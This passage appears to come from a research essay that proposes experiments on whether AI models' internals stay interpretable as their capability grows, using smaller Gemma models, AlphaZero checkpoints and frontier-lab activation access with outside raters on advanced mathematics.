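Researchers could also use open models to test whether a trend is reliable enough to extrapolate. They could forecast the readability of the largest Gemma model from the four smaller ones and then check the forecast, as Madsen and colleagues did for models with a built-in concept module.

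The biggest gap would be in tasks where the model exceeds human experts, because a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model does so on few tasks. Copies of a chess program such as AlphaZero, saved as it improved from beginner to beyond the world champion, would cover the whole range of ability in one domain. That experiment could show whether the curve exists, but not where frontier language models are on it.

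To locate frontier models relative to the peak, researchers would need access to their activations, which only the laboratories can provide for closed models. They would also need smaller models from the same family and figures for training cost, because the recovery cost can't be interpreted without them. Outsiders could still choose the tasks, recruit the raters and publish their predictions before the laboratory runs the tests. Advanced mathematics would be the most useful subject because models improved rapidly on FrontierMath Tier 4 between July 2025 and September 2026. Comparing models released over that period could show whether explanations became less useful to mathematicians as the models overtook them.
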